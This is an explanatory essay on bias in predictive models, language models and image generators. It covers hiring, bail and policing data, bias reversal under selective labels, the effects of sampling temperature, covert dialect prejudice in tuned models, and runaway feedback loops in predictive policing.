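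Isley and colleagues then worked with the admissions staff to build a different set of features, a list of 396 things that should matter, such as past courses and work experience. They had a language model score every application on these features. Models trained on them showed almost no bias when the gender cues changed, and selected better applicants, as judged by the original scores.

The models with embeddings predicted the prejudiced scores more accurately than the rubric models did, but the original scores less accurately. An engineer who had only the prejudiced scores would have chosen the worse model. The embeddings contained extra information, but much of its value came from showing which applicants had lost points for being women.

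This comparison somewhat favours the rubric, because the researchers built it with the same admissions staff whose scores they treated as the truth. A rubric also can't remove a prejudice about something it includes. In another simulation, the researchers altered the scores to reward graduates in economics, business and engineering, most of whom were men. The rubric models still showed no bias when gender cues changed, but the quality of the selected applicants fell as the reward grew.

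The experiment suggests another explanation for the behaviour of Amazon's recruiting tool. Even without added prejudice, the models with embeddings favoured female versions of an application by 0.64 points (±0.56), although the officers' scores showed no significant gender gap once the researchers accounted for the rubric. The researchers suspect that the embeddings missed some relevant qualities more common among women, so the models used gender as a stand-in. Amazon's models might similarly have penalised the word "women's" because they lacked information relevant to the job, even if past hiring had been fair.

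### Do arrests measure offending?

Arrests are probably the most disputed label. A rearrest appears in the records only if a person does something the police treat as an offence and the police catch them. If 4% of the drivers in each of two groups carry drugs, and police search a random 10% of one group and 5% of the other, they will catch 0.4% of the first and 0.2% of the second, so the records will show a twofold difference between groups that carry drugs at the same rate.

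There is evidence that records can overstate real differences between groups. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) cites a study by Feigenberg and Miller in which Texas police stopped Black motorists at higher rates than white motorists without a matching increase in how often they found contraband. It also cites work by Rose on a reform that sharply reduced prison sentences for technical violations, which are breaches of probation rules. The reform nearly eliminated the racial gap in imprisonment without significantly widening the gap in reoffending, so the violations may have been a weaker sign of risk for Black people. Mayson's marijuana figures, which show similar use but very different arrest rates, are also consistent with this.

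Li and colleagues describe a study by Fogliato, Chouldechova and G'Sell which found that if arrest labels are even slightly biased, a model that looks fair when predicting rearrest may be unfair when judged by actual reoffending.

Defenders of arrest data can reply that the problem depends on the offence. Police have a lot of discretion over whom to search for drugs, but less over a robbery that a victim has reported and described. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) also reports similar main results for New York defendants whether the outcome is rearrest alone or missed court dates alone, and missed court dates don't depend on police patrols. Biased policing therefore can't easily explain all of the results, although poverty could affect whether someone gets to court.

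I find the case against using arrests to measure offending persuasive for drug offences, but I wouldn't assume the same distortion for every crime. For crimes with a victim, surveys that ask victims about offenders would be a more independent check. For drugs and weapons, the best check would be random searches, which would be hard to justify legally.

### When biased searches make a model more lenient

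Search records have an advantage over arrest records because they show when the police were wrong. They are also an example of selective labels, because officers learn whether somebody was carrying contraband only if they search that person. *Bias In, Bias Out? Evaluating the Folk Wisdom* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) showed that this selection can reverse the usual effect of prejudice.

In their model, officers search a person if

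P(contraband | X, U, R) ≥ c − τR

- X is what the records contain, such as age and location.
- U is what the officer sees but doesn't record, such as suspicious behaviour.
- R is 1 for a Black person and 0 for a white person.
- c is the cost of a search, compared with a benefit of 1 for finding contraband.
- τ is the officers' bias. If c is 0.20 and τ is 0.15, they search white people with at least a 20% chance of carrying contraband, and Black people with at least a 5% chance.

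Suppose 100 Black and 100 white pedestrians look identical in the records. In each group, 20 people behave suspiciously, and 6 of them carry contraband. Of the other 80, only 4 do. Officers with this bias search all the Black pedestrians, but only the 20 white pedestrians who behave suspiciously. What a model learns depends on its label:

| Label | Black pedestrians | White pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
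| Contraband found, using only people whom officers searched | 10 of 100 (10%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Searched or not, using everyone | 100 of 100 (100%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Searched and contraband found, using everyone | 10 of 100 (10%) | 6 of 100 (6%) |

The true rate is 10% in both groups, but a model trained on the results of searches would rate white pedestrians as three times as risky, because the police searched only the most suspicious of them. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. A model inherits the officers' bias if it is trained on their decisions to search, or if it counts everyone they didn't search as innocent.

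Their three theorems generalise the rows of the table. They compare people with the same recorded features and ask what happens as officers become more biased against Black people:

1. If the model predicts the results of searches, its estimate of Black people's risk falls or stays the same. Its estimates for white people don't change.
2. If it predicts the decision to search, its estimate for Black people rises or stays the same.
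3. If it predicts whether officers both searched someone and found contraband, its estimate for Black people also rises or stays the same.

The theorems describe how the predictions change as the officers' bias changes. They do not establish whether the predictions are fair at a given level of bias. In the example, the reversed model is plainly unfair to white pedestrians.

Similarly, a hiring manager who sets a higher bar for Black applicants hires fewer of them, but those hired are unusually good in ways the records don't show. A model trained on employees' performance will overestimate how well Black applicants in general would perform and recommend more of them. Barocas and Selbst had noted the same possibility, but Rambachan and Roth turned it into a general result.

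Bias reversal requires several assumptions. Officers must have useful information that the model lacks, and they must record the results of searches honestly. If they plant evidence on Black people or ignore evidence against white people, the first theorem no longer applies. The bias must also work by leading officers to search on weaker suspicion. Stereotypes, or less accurate judgments about one group, could have other effects. The model must also be given people's race or infer it almost perfectly. If it can infer race only roughly, the gap between groups can widen or narrow.

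Rambachan and Roth tested the theorems on New York police records of more than 350,000 searches from 2008 to 2013. They used half of the searches to predict who was carrying contraband, with the officer's stated reason for the stop as one feature. In the other half, they deleted the results of searches of people with low predicted risk, using a more lenient cutoff for white people than for Black people. They always kept the results of half of these searches, but varied the share that involved Black people from 80% to 95%. They then trained new models without the officers' reasons.

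As the simulated bias grew, the model trained on search results put fewer Black people in the top half of predicted risk, while the other two models put more there. The effect can therefore appear in realistic data with a finite number of records, but these results don't show how large it is in real policing, because the researchers chose which information to hide and added the bias themselves.

The theory helps predict which real systems will inherit bias. A model trained on the decisions of the St George's selectors belongs in the second row of the table. Rearrest data resembles the third row, because people who reoffend without getting caught count as not having reoffended. The Dutch tax office's model would also belong there if the office treated unchecked applications as correct.

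Bias reversal may also have inflated the estimates of white people's risk in Jung and colleagues' study of police frisks, if officers frisked white people only when they saw something especially suspicious. The racial gaps in that study were large enough to remain even if such errors were considerable.

### Estimating the outcomes nobody saw

The bail study by Kleinberg and colleagues tested a model's choices using New York's near-random assignment of cases to strict and lenient judges. Arnold and colleagues used the same near-random assignment to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

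No judge releases every defendant, so the researchers use the records of judges who release most defendants to estimate how often all defendants would miss court or be rearrested if released. Suppose that the rate of such misconduct among released Black defendants is 30% for judges who release 70%, 32% for those who release 80% and 34% for those who release 90%. Extending that trend gives an estimated rate of 36% if everyone were released.

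This makes it possible to compare defendants who would behave in the same way. For those who would commit misconduct,

release rate = (overall release rate × misconduct rate among those released) / misconduct rate if everyone were released

The judge who releases 80% of defendants releases 0.80 × 0.32 / 0.36, or about 71%, of those who would misbehave, and 0.80 × 0.68 / 0.64, or 85%, of those who would behave well. The researchers can then repeat both calculations for white defendants and compare the results.

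New York judges released white defendants at a rate 6.8 percentage points higher than Black defendants. On the most conservative estimate, 4.2 points of this gap (62%) remained between defendants who would have behaved the same way if released. Differences in misconduct explained the rest. So part of the recorded difference in risk was real, meaning it didn't result from which defendants judges chose to release, but that part was far too small to justify the whole gap in release rates.

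The main weakness is the extrapolation. If the pattern bends sharply as release rates approach 100%, the estimates will be wrong, although Arnold and colleagues got similar results when they extrapolated in several different ways. The method also recovers only what the courts would have recorded, so it can't reveal crimes the police missed or correct for heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods. The 4.2 points include accurate statistical discrimination, so they don't measure prejudice alone.

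In their later paper, Arnold and colleagues applied the method to an algorithm. They trained a conventional model on released defendants, using 12 common features such as previous convictions but not race. Among defendants who would behave in the same way, its risk scores were 2.5 percentage points higher for Black people. They show that the gap equals

Γ₁β₁ + Γ₂β₂ + … + Γₖβₖ

Here Γ is how much a feature differs between Black and white defendants with the same conduct, and β is the feature's weight in the model. If Black defendants were 10 percentage points more likely than white defendants with the same conduct to have a previous felony conviction, and the model added 15 points of risk for that conviction, the feature would contribute 1.5 points to the gap.

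Filling in the missing outcomes reduced the model's average squared error by about 12.5% but barely changed the racial gap, so the gap here came mainly from the features rather than from which defendants had labels. To remove the gap, the researchers subtracted the racial difference Γ from each feature for Black defendants before training. The final model had no gap by this measure, and its error was still 12.1% lower than the conventional model's.

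This measure of fairness generally conflicts with calibration when base rates differ. The correction also requires the court to use each defendant's race, and Arnold and colleagues warn that this might itself be illegal discrimination.

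## Evidence on language models and image generators

Most of the models described so far learned from records collected for a particular purpose. Language models and image generators learn from a large part of the public web, and companies then tune them to avoid prejudiced output. The evidence only partly supports the hope that so much data would dilute any one institution's prejudice, or that tuning would remove what was left. Tuning works well on openly prejudiced output, but much less well on prejudice that appears only in a model's choices. It is less clear whether these models exaggerate what they learn, because researchers have compared them with very different baselines.

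### How frequency becomes probability

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in existing text. The loss for each prediction is −log q, where q is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose the words "the engineer said that" come before "he" 70 times in the training text and before "she" 30 times. If the model gives "he" a probability of q and "she" a probability of 1 − q, its average loss is

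−0.7 × log q − 0.3 × log(1 − q)

This is lowest when q is 0.7, so training pushes the model towards the proportions in the text, whether those reflect the number of male engineers or the habits of people who write about them. *AI biases as asymmetries*, a 2025 review, describes both word embeddings and the attention heads of newer models (the parts that relate the words in a passage to one another) as records of how unevenly words occur together.

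The program then chooses a word. If it always takes the most likely one, it calls every engineer "he", for the same reason that the most accurate guess sent all of group A to interview in the earlier example. If it draws a word at random using the model's probabilities, it calls 70% of engineers "he". Many systems also have a setting called temperature, T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

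| How the program chooses | Engineers who become "he" |
|---|---|
| Likeliest word every time | 100% |
| Sampling, temperature 0.5 | 84% |
| Sampling, temperature 0.7 | 77% |
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 70% |
| Sampling, temperature 2 | 60% |

Sampling at a temperature of 1 therefore doesn't exaggerate anything by itself. Lower temperatures make text more predictable but exaggerate whatever is already common.

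This arithmetic describes a base model, one that nobody has tuned yet. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common tuning method, people judge the model's answers, and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely. After that, the model's probabilities need not match the proportions in any text.

### Image generators and their captions

Settings matter for images too. A diffusion model, the kind behind many image generators, starts from random noise and removes it step by step. At each step it makes one estimate using the prompt and another without it, and a setting called guidance, w, stretches the difference between them:

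guided estimate = estimate with prompt + w × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

A higher guidance weight w makes the pictures fit the prompt better but also makes them more alike. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) trained models on pictures with a known bias, such as faces in which most of the young people were women and most of the old people were men. They then changed only the generation settings. The pictures were less biased than the training data with low guidance and few steps, and more biased with high guidance.

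Roos and colleagues also tested Stable Diffusion 2.1, a widely used generator from 2022, with the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer". Changing only the number of steps moved the share of men from 94.9% to 98.7%. They didn't estimate the share of men among lawyers in the training data, so they couldn't tell whether either figure was an exaggeration. But picture quality stopped improving while the share of men was still rising, so a company could probably use fewer steps with little loss of quality.

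Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, did make the comparison with training data, for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5. For each of 62 occupations, they generated 500 pictures with each of four short prompts and compared them with training pictures whose captions named the occupation. If G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T the percentage in the training pictures, then

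amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

Women made up 25% of the engineers in the training pictures but only 10% of those in the generated pictures, an amplification of 15 points. The captions explain this difference. Among training pictures whose captions mentioned the person's gender, 40% of the engineers were women, compared with 10% among the rest. The prompts didn't mention gender, so the model's output matched the training pictures whose captions didn't mention it either.

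People tend to mention gender when it surprises them. The captions did so for 68% of female mechanics and 30% of male ones. Captions and prompts differed in other ways as well. A "president" in the captions was often the president of a company, while the model usually drew a national leader. Seshadri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with better-matched captions. These are the averages for Stable Diffusion 1.4:

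| Comparison | Amplification, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Similar captions without gender words | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure slightly understates amplification, because many of those captions state the person's gender and the model nearly always followed them. For captions that didn't state gender, amplification was 2.05 points. With the ordinary prompts, about a third of the original effect remained after matching, and for two of the four prompts the remainder was too large to attribute to chance.

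This is a strong objection to the usual way of measuring amplification in generated pictures, but it is less reassuring for people who use them. A company that types a short prompt for a picture of an engineer will get a man nine times out of ten. The wording of the prompt can also reverse the result. A "portrait photo of an attorney" usually showed a man, while "a photo of an attorney at work" more often showed a woman.

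### Prejudice that appears only in indirect tests

Asking a tuned language model whether it is prejudiced will almost certainly produce a reassuring answer, so researchers have borrowed indirect methods from psychology and linguistics to test for prejudice.

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested twelve models without mentioning race. The models were versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the last from June 2023. The study used 2,019 tweets in African American English and translated each into standard American English, so that "I be so happy" became "I am so happy". The models had to predict what sort of person had written each version. The results were similar with a second collection, in which the tweets in the two dialects had different meanings.

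All of these models tended to match speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the defendant's words were the only evidence, the models chose conviction for 68.7% of the texts in African American English and 62.1% of those in standard English. When the defendant had committed first-degree murder and the sentence was either life or death, they chose death for 27.7% of the African American English texts and 22.8% of the standard English ones. Hofmann and colleagues counted whichever outcome had the higher probability, so a small change in the probabilities could have produced a larger change in the verdicts. Tests with Appalachian English and with garbled text suggested that the models weren't just penalizing all non-standard writing.

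The adjectives the models linked to the dialect were closest to those people chose for African Americans in a 1933 survey. Hofmann and colleagues call the models' stereotypes more negative than any experiments have recorded in people. But the comparison is uneven, because the people surveyed knew they were describing African Americans, whereas the models were given only text in the dialect. People judging the same tweets might also have been harsher than those who filled in a questionnaire.

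In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar split between direct and indirect tests. They tested eight tuned models between March and May 2024: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two versions of Claude 3 and four models based on Meta's Llama. GPT-4 did very well on direct tests. When a question didn't contain enough information to choose between two people, it gave that as its answer 98% of the time.

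In the indirect word test, a model had to assign each word in a list to one of two groups. The preprint *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024) scores the answer by adding the shares of each group's words that fit the stereotype, then subtracting 1. The score is 0 if half of each group's words fit the stereotype. In one example, GPT-4 divided 14 school subjects equally between "girl" and "boy". Five of the seven subjects it assigned to "girl" were humanities and five of the seven it assigned to "boy" were sciences, so the score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. When GPT-4 had to divide pleasant and unpleasant words between "white" and "black", it assigned every pleasant word to "white" and every unpleasant one to "black", for the maximum score of 1.

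In a second test, the models made decisions. For example, a model wrote short profiles of a Black and a white job candidate, then recommended one for an executive job and the other for a secretarial job. GPT-4 was more likely to recommend the white candidate as the executive. Across the eight models, each test found bias for 19 of 21 stereotypes, although the decisions were less biased than the word associations. The decisions tended to favour gay candidates, so not every bias was against a disadvantaged group.

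These tests force a model to give somebody the worse job. GPT-4 treated groups almost equally in a separate set of 70 yes-or-no decisions, which are more like an employer screening applicants one at a time. But an employer with one vacancy eventually has to compare people, and a small preference could then matter.

### What tuning changes

To find out what tuning does, researchers need to compare models before and after it. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with its successor, GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, made a cleaner comparison using two versions of Llama 3 70B that shared their initial training and differed only in tuning. They asked both versions how far they agreed with racial stereotypes, then had them pair "black" and "white" with other words, such as "revolver" and "wallet".

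| Models | Measure | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 | Favourability of adjectives for African Americans, from −2 to 2 | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 | Favourability of adjectives for speakers of the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |
| Llama 3 70B | Agreement with stated stereotypes about "black" | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | Word pairings that fit the stereotype (50% is neutral) | 64.1% | 91.4% |

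In both comparisons, tuning greatly improved the answers to direct questions, did not significantly change the dialect stereotypes, and made the word pairings much worse. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that this happens because people know to look for open racism. Developers filter it out of the training data and train models to avoid it, but common tuning datasets contain no examples that teach a model to treat the two dialects equally.

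Sun and colleagues instead think that the tuned model makes stereotyped word pairings because it treats "black" and "white" as colours, which don't trigger the safeguards it learned for race. When they replaced the two words with names such as DeShawn and Jake, stereotyped pairings fell to 38.5%, below the neutral level. To test their explanation, they replaced the internal representation of the two words in the smaller Llama 3 8B with one from a phrase that was clearly about race. Stereotyped pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%.

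This is good evidence that the explanation is at least partly right, but it also makes the 91.4% harder to interpret. "Black" has negative associations as a colour as well as a race, so a model that pairs the word with unpleasant ones may not associate a Black applicant with them. Sun and colleagues also had the model give its most likely answer every time, which can turn a slight preference into a nearly universal one. The doubt about colour words also applies to the strongest results in Bai and colleagues' word test. Models in that test showed less bias with African and Arab names and none with Asian or Hispanic ones. The doubt doesn't apply to Hofmann and colleagues' results, because their prompts never used those words.

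Tuning can sometimes reduce bias even when the prompt doesn't ask about it directly. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (2024), Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues had 77 models complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". Completions from nearly all the base models favoured the in-group and disparaged others, but only some of the tuned models showed the same bias.

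### Age and experience in generated résumés

Few developers would think to tune a model against the stereotype that women are younger than men. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) chose to study it in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, partly because it is easy to check against US census data, which show no systematic age difference between men and women at work.

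In nearly 1.4 million online images and videos, women were consistently younger than men. Among celebrities whose real ages were known, the gap was 6.5 years on the film site IMDb and about 3.3 years on Wikipedia. Text had the same pattern. In GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019, social roles more strongly associated with men also tended to be more strongly associated with older age, with a correlation of 0.87.

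In June 2024, researchers had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, write résumés for 54 occupations. They gave it 16 female and 16 male names, chosen to be similar in popularity, ethnicity and apparent age, and requested 20 résumés for each pairing of name and occupation, 34,560 in all. On average, the women were 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.92 years less experience. When they left out the names and had ChatGPT choose each applicant's gender, it still made the men 1.3 years older.

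ChatGPT then scored the résumés from 1 to 100. Older applicants got higher scores, and each ten years of age raised men's scores about 0.4 points more than women's. Among the youngest applicants, women scored higher than men. Men's extra gain from age was small, but a recruiter who interviewed only the top few candidates might still notice it, since most scores were close together.

Guilbeault and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7, which would slightly exaggerate common patterns, but the results held when they changed it. The age gap was therefore probably in the model's probabilities, not just in how ChatGPT sampled words from them. They describe ChatGPT as amplifying the stereotype, but they mean that ChatGPT could spread it further. They compared the résumés with the census and with other résumés, but didn't measure the gap in GPT-4o mini's training data, which may well have portrayed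 women as younger than men by more than 1.6 years.

### How often models exaggerate real differences

Groups of people differ in some ways, and a model could exaggerate or understate those differences. In *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Plečko (2026) compared ten tuned models with three large American surveys from 2023, which covered marijuana use and diabetes by race, and income by sex.

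For each survey, Plečko took 8,192 real respondents and had the models fill in some of each person's details. For example, a model received a person's race, sex and age, and wrote a short story mentioning their education, their income and whether they smoked marijuana every month. A second model extracted the answers from the story. Plečko sampled at a temperature of 1, so the sampling method shouldn't have exaggerated any patterns in the models' output.

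The analysis divides each group difference into parts. In the racial gap in diabetes, one part runs through education, income, weight and exercise, another comes from differences such as age, and a direct part remains when all of these are equal. Plečko counted a part as amplified if it was larger in the model than in the survey, dampened if it was smaller, and reversed if it went in the opposite direction. The table covers differences that put women or minorities at a disadvantage.

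| Model | Amplified | Dampened | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 15% | 56% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 30% | 59% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 41% | 33% | 26% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44% | 30% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41% | 44% | 15% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 44% | 11% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 37% | 56% | 7% |
| Phi-4 | 22% | 56% | 22% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 44% | 48% | 7% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 15% | 41% | 44% |

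Every model dampened or reversed more of these differences than it amplified. Even a tiny increase counts as amplification, so a model that copied the surveys perfectly except for random noise would appear to amplify about half of the differences. The figures in the table therefore suggest that these models, if anything, tend to understate them. But the baseline is the real world, so a model that understates a difference has still exaggerated its training data if the web understates that difference even more.

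Understating a difference can also cause harm. In the survey, the direct part of the diabetes gap was 5.7 percentage points, with Black and Hispanic people more likely to have the disease. In Qwen 3.5 27B, it was 1.8 points in the opposite direction. A clinic that used this model to decide whom to test could miss patients who need treatment, much as the hospital algorithm that predicted costs did. Gemma 3 27B made the opposite mistake about marijuana. In the survey, minorities were 3.8 points less likely than similar white people to use it every month, but in the model's stories they were 4.3 points more likely.

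### Do these biases grow with each generation?

*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, a July 2026 commentary, claims that many of these biases appear to increase with each new generation of models. It cites five studies, including one by Hofmann and colleagues and one by Bai and colleagues. Those two mainly compared larger models with smaller ones, which is different from comparing newer models with older ones, because companies also release small new models and keep large old ones in use.

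In Hofmann and colleagues' study, larger models had stronger stereotypes about African American English but weaker ones about African Americans named directly. Their comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 comes closest to a test of successive generations. The strength of the dialect stereotypes rose from 0.153 to 0.187, but with only nine prompts for each model, the increase could easily be due to chance. Hofmann and colleagues nevertheless warn that models trained with human feedback have stronger covert prejudice, which is a stronger claim than their test supports.

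Bai and colleagues found that larger models had more biased word associations, but that bias in decisions seemed unrelated to size. The finding on decisions doesn't support the claim, and it is the more relevant one because institutions mostly care about decisions. Plečko's results, which the commentary doesn't cite, are also mixed. The larger Llama and Gemma models amplified slightly more differences than the smaller ones, while the larger Qwen model amplified far fewer.

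The other three studies concern different biases, so evidence that one bias grew wouldn't show that the others did. *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (2025) summarises one of these studies, by Yachao Zhao and colleagues, as evidence that explicit and implicit bias often diverge and that reducing explicit bias may not affect implicit bias. Lehr and colleagues studied judgments of character from faces. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, studied biases about groups the models had never encountered.

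The commentary bases its view that models do more than mirror their training data partly on a study of image generators by Bianchi and colleagues. Roos and colleagues point out that this study compared the generated pictures with real-world statistics. That comparison can't show whether a model exaggerated its training data or repeated exaggerations already in it.

None of the experiments above tested a model released in late 2026, and even recent summaries rely on much older systems. The executive summary of the Gender Equity Policy Institute's *How AI Fails Women* (October 2026), for example, names only one language model, GPT-4. Current models are far more capable, and companies have changed how they tune them, so these effects could now be considerably larger or smaller.

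The commentary calls for a public register of biases in AI models, and for companies to keep old models available and give researchers access to versions saved at successive stages of training. With that access, researchers could test the commentary's claim properly by running the same indirect tests on every generation of one company's models, before and after tuning, to see whether bias had grown and at which stage.

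## Evidence on whether deployed models make institutional bias grow

Most of the tests so far measured a model's output before anyone had acted on it. Once an institution uses a model, an error can grow in two more ways. In a feedback loop, the model's output affects the records that it or a later model learns from, so the error may grow over time. An error can also spread if many institutions use the same model, because they may all wrongly reject the same people, who then have nowhere else to apply.

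### Predicting drug crime in Oakland

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to suggest where officers should patrol. PredPol, one of the best-known American products, adapted a model of earthquakes. Each recorded crime temporarily raises the predicted crime rate at that place, much as an earthquake makes aftershocks more likely:

predicted rate = μ + the sum, over past crimes there, of θω × e^(−ω × time since the crime)

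Here μ is the place's background rate, θ is the number of further crimes expected after each one, and ω is how quickly the effect fades. The formula uses only recorded crimes, so a place where police record a larger share of crimes gets a higher prediction.

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) ran this algorithm on police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. Police had made about 200 times as many drug arrests in two areas with mostly non-white and poor residents as in other places. A national health survey suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city. In a simulation of 2011, the algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at roughly the same rate.

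This is "bias in, bias out", because the simulated patrols added nothing to the records. To study feedback, Lum and Isaac then assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the data. The algorithm then predicted, with increasing confidence, that most crime would happen in the places it was already targeting. The simulation shows how the algorithm would respond to the extra records, but it doesn't test whether police would find 20% more crime.

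According to Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, PredPol objected that it doesn't predict drug crimes, because police can enforce drug laws selectively. Others pointed out that the company uses crime reports, not arrests. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum answers that the Oakland data were also a version of the police department's crime reports. This answers the second objection better than the first, because the reports were still about drug crimes.

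### Two districts with equal crime

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, worked out what happens when a model learns only from crimes that patrols discover. They treated the records of two districts as an urn of balls, one colour for each district. Every day an officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the district it represents. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

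Suppose districts A and B have equal crime rates and start with one record each. This is one possible run, leaving out the days when the officer finds nothing:

| Discovery | District | Records for A | Records for B | Chance that the next patrol goes to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | A | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 2 | A | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| 3 | B | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| 4 | A | 4 | 2 | 67% |
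| 5 | A | 5 | 2 | 71% |

Lopsided runs are common. The chance that all five discoveries happen in the same district is 1 in 3, compared with 1 in 16 if the officer chose the district by tossing a coin each day.

Ensign and colleagues show that A's long-run share of the patrols is a random draw from a beta distribution whose shape depends only on the starting records. With one record each, every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. If biased policing had left A with 60 records and B with 40, A's share would usually settle between 50% and 70%, and would average 60%. So when crime rates are equal, the loop makes the original disparity permanent but doesn't, on average, enlarge it.

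Unequal crime rates produce the runaway loop in the paper's title. If an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, B eventually gets every patrol, but this could take a very long time. B's records grow roughly in proportion to A's records raised to the power of 1.1, so for B's share of patrols to rise from 50% to 90%, A's records would have to grow to about 3.5 billion times their original number. The process is faster when crime rates differ more, or when the model discards old records, as PredPol's does.

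Residents also report crimes, and in the model they do so wherever the police happen to be. This pulls the patrols back towards the true rates. The long-run share for the district with less crime becomes

share = (1 + κ)/2 − √( ((1 + κ)/2)² − λκ )

where λ is the share it should get. If reports and discoveries have equal weight, κ is the sum of the two crime rates divided by the difference between them. The table applies the formula to the example above and to estimated drug use in three Oakland neighbourhoods. It gives the share of patrols for the district with more crime.

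| Districts | Share matching true crime | Discoveries only | Reports and discoveries equally weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime on 11% and 10% of visits | 52.4% | 100% | 53.6% |
| The two Oakland neighbourhoods with the most records | 56.7% | 100% | 59.9% |
| The Oakland neighbourhood with the most records and a random one | 61.0% | 100% | 65.9% |

Residents' reports therefore remove most of the distortion in this model, but the model assumes that residents report crime at its true rate. Lum and Isaac point out that reporting depends on how much a community trusts the police. Ensign and colleagues also found that PredPol's own algorithm still seemed prone to runaway feedback when they simulated it with both kinds of record.

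### Correcting the loop

As a correction, Ensign and colleagues propose discarding a share of the crimes police find in each district equal to that district's share of patrols. Suppose an officer spends 90 days in district A and 10 in district B, and finds a crime on 20% of days in each. The officer finds 18 crimes in A and 2 in B. The department then discards 90% of the crimes found in A and 10% of those found in B. An average of 1.8 remain for each district, which correctly suggests equal crime rates.

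This works because the chance of keeping a record from A is now

(share of patrols in A) × (crime rate in A) × (share of patrols in B)

For B, the two patrol shares are the same and only the crime rate differs. A police department wouldn't need access to the software's code, because it only has to filter the input data. It should not filter residents' reports, because the patrols didn't cause them.

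In simulations of PredPol over a year, uncorrected predictions varied wildly between runs, while corrected ones fluctuated around the true rates. But the correction throws away a lot of data (82% in the example). It also assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they search people more aggressively in A, the records will still overstate crime there after the correction.

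### What happened in Los Angeles

The Oakland study did not use predictions from an actual deployment, as The Markup (2021) notes. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed a randomised trial in three Los Angeles police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Every day, officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. Either the algorithm or a police analyst chose that day's boxes, and officers didn't know which.

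The racial make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly between days when police used the algorithm's boxes and days when they used the analysts' boxes. Total arrests in each division were about the same or slightly lower with the algorithm. Arrests roughly doubled inside the algorithm's boxes, but those boxes had more crime. Arrests per crime were similar to those in the analysts' boxes in two divisions and lower in the third (8.5% against 14.9%).

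This is good evidence that the algorithm did not immediately make arrests more unequal than the analysts' maps did. But if the analysts' choices were biased, the algorithm's could have been equally biased. The Markup also says PredPol's founders conducted the research, so they had an interest in the result.

The trial is a weak test of feedback. The algorithm used burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, which victims usually report, and the urn model predicts little distortion from such records. Algorithm days and analyst days also alternated within the same divisions, so any distortion that patrols caused in the records would have affected the maps on both kinds of day. A better trial would assign whole divisions to one method for several years and update each division's predictions only from its own records. Nobody has yet shown the runaway loop in a real police force, although how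 it could happen is well understood.

### Training on a model's own output

Developers train new models on data from the web, which now contains a lot of text and pictures that models produced or labelled. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied when this makes bias grow. In each round of their set-up, the developer adds m examples labelled by people and k labelled by the current model, then trains a new model on everything collected so far.

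Their condition for stability is consistent calibration, which is different from the calibration of risk scores. It means that the bias in a model's output is always within some small amount δ of the bias in its training data, whatever that data's labels are. If this holds, and δ doesn't grow as the dataset does, the model's bias never moves further from the bias in the original human labels than

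(m + k) / m × δ

If every new model adds the full δ to the bias of its training data, the data's bias stops growing when the new human labels lower it as much as the new model labels raise it. This happens when the data's bias is kδ/m above its original level. A model trained on that data adds another δ, which gives the formula.

If δ is 2 percentage points and people label half of the new examples, the total drift is at most 4 points. If people label only a tenth, the limit is 20 points. If they label none, there is no limit.

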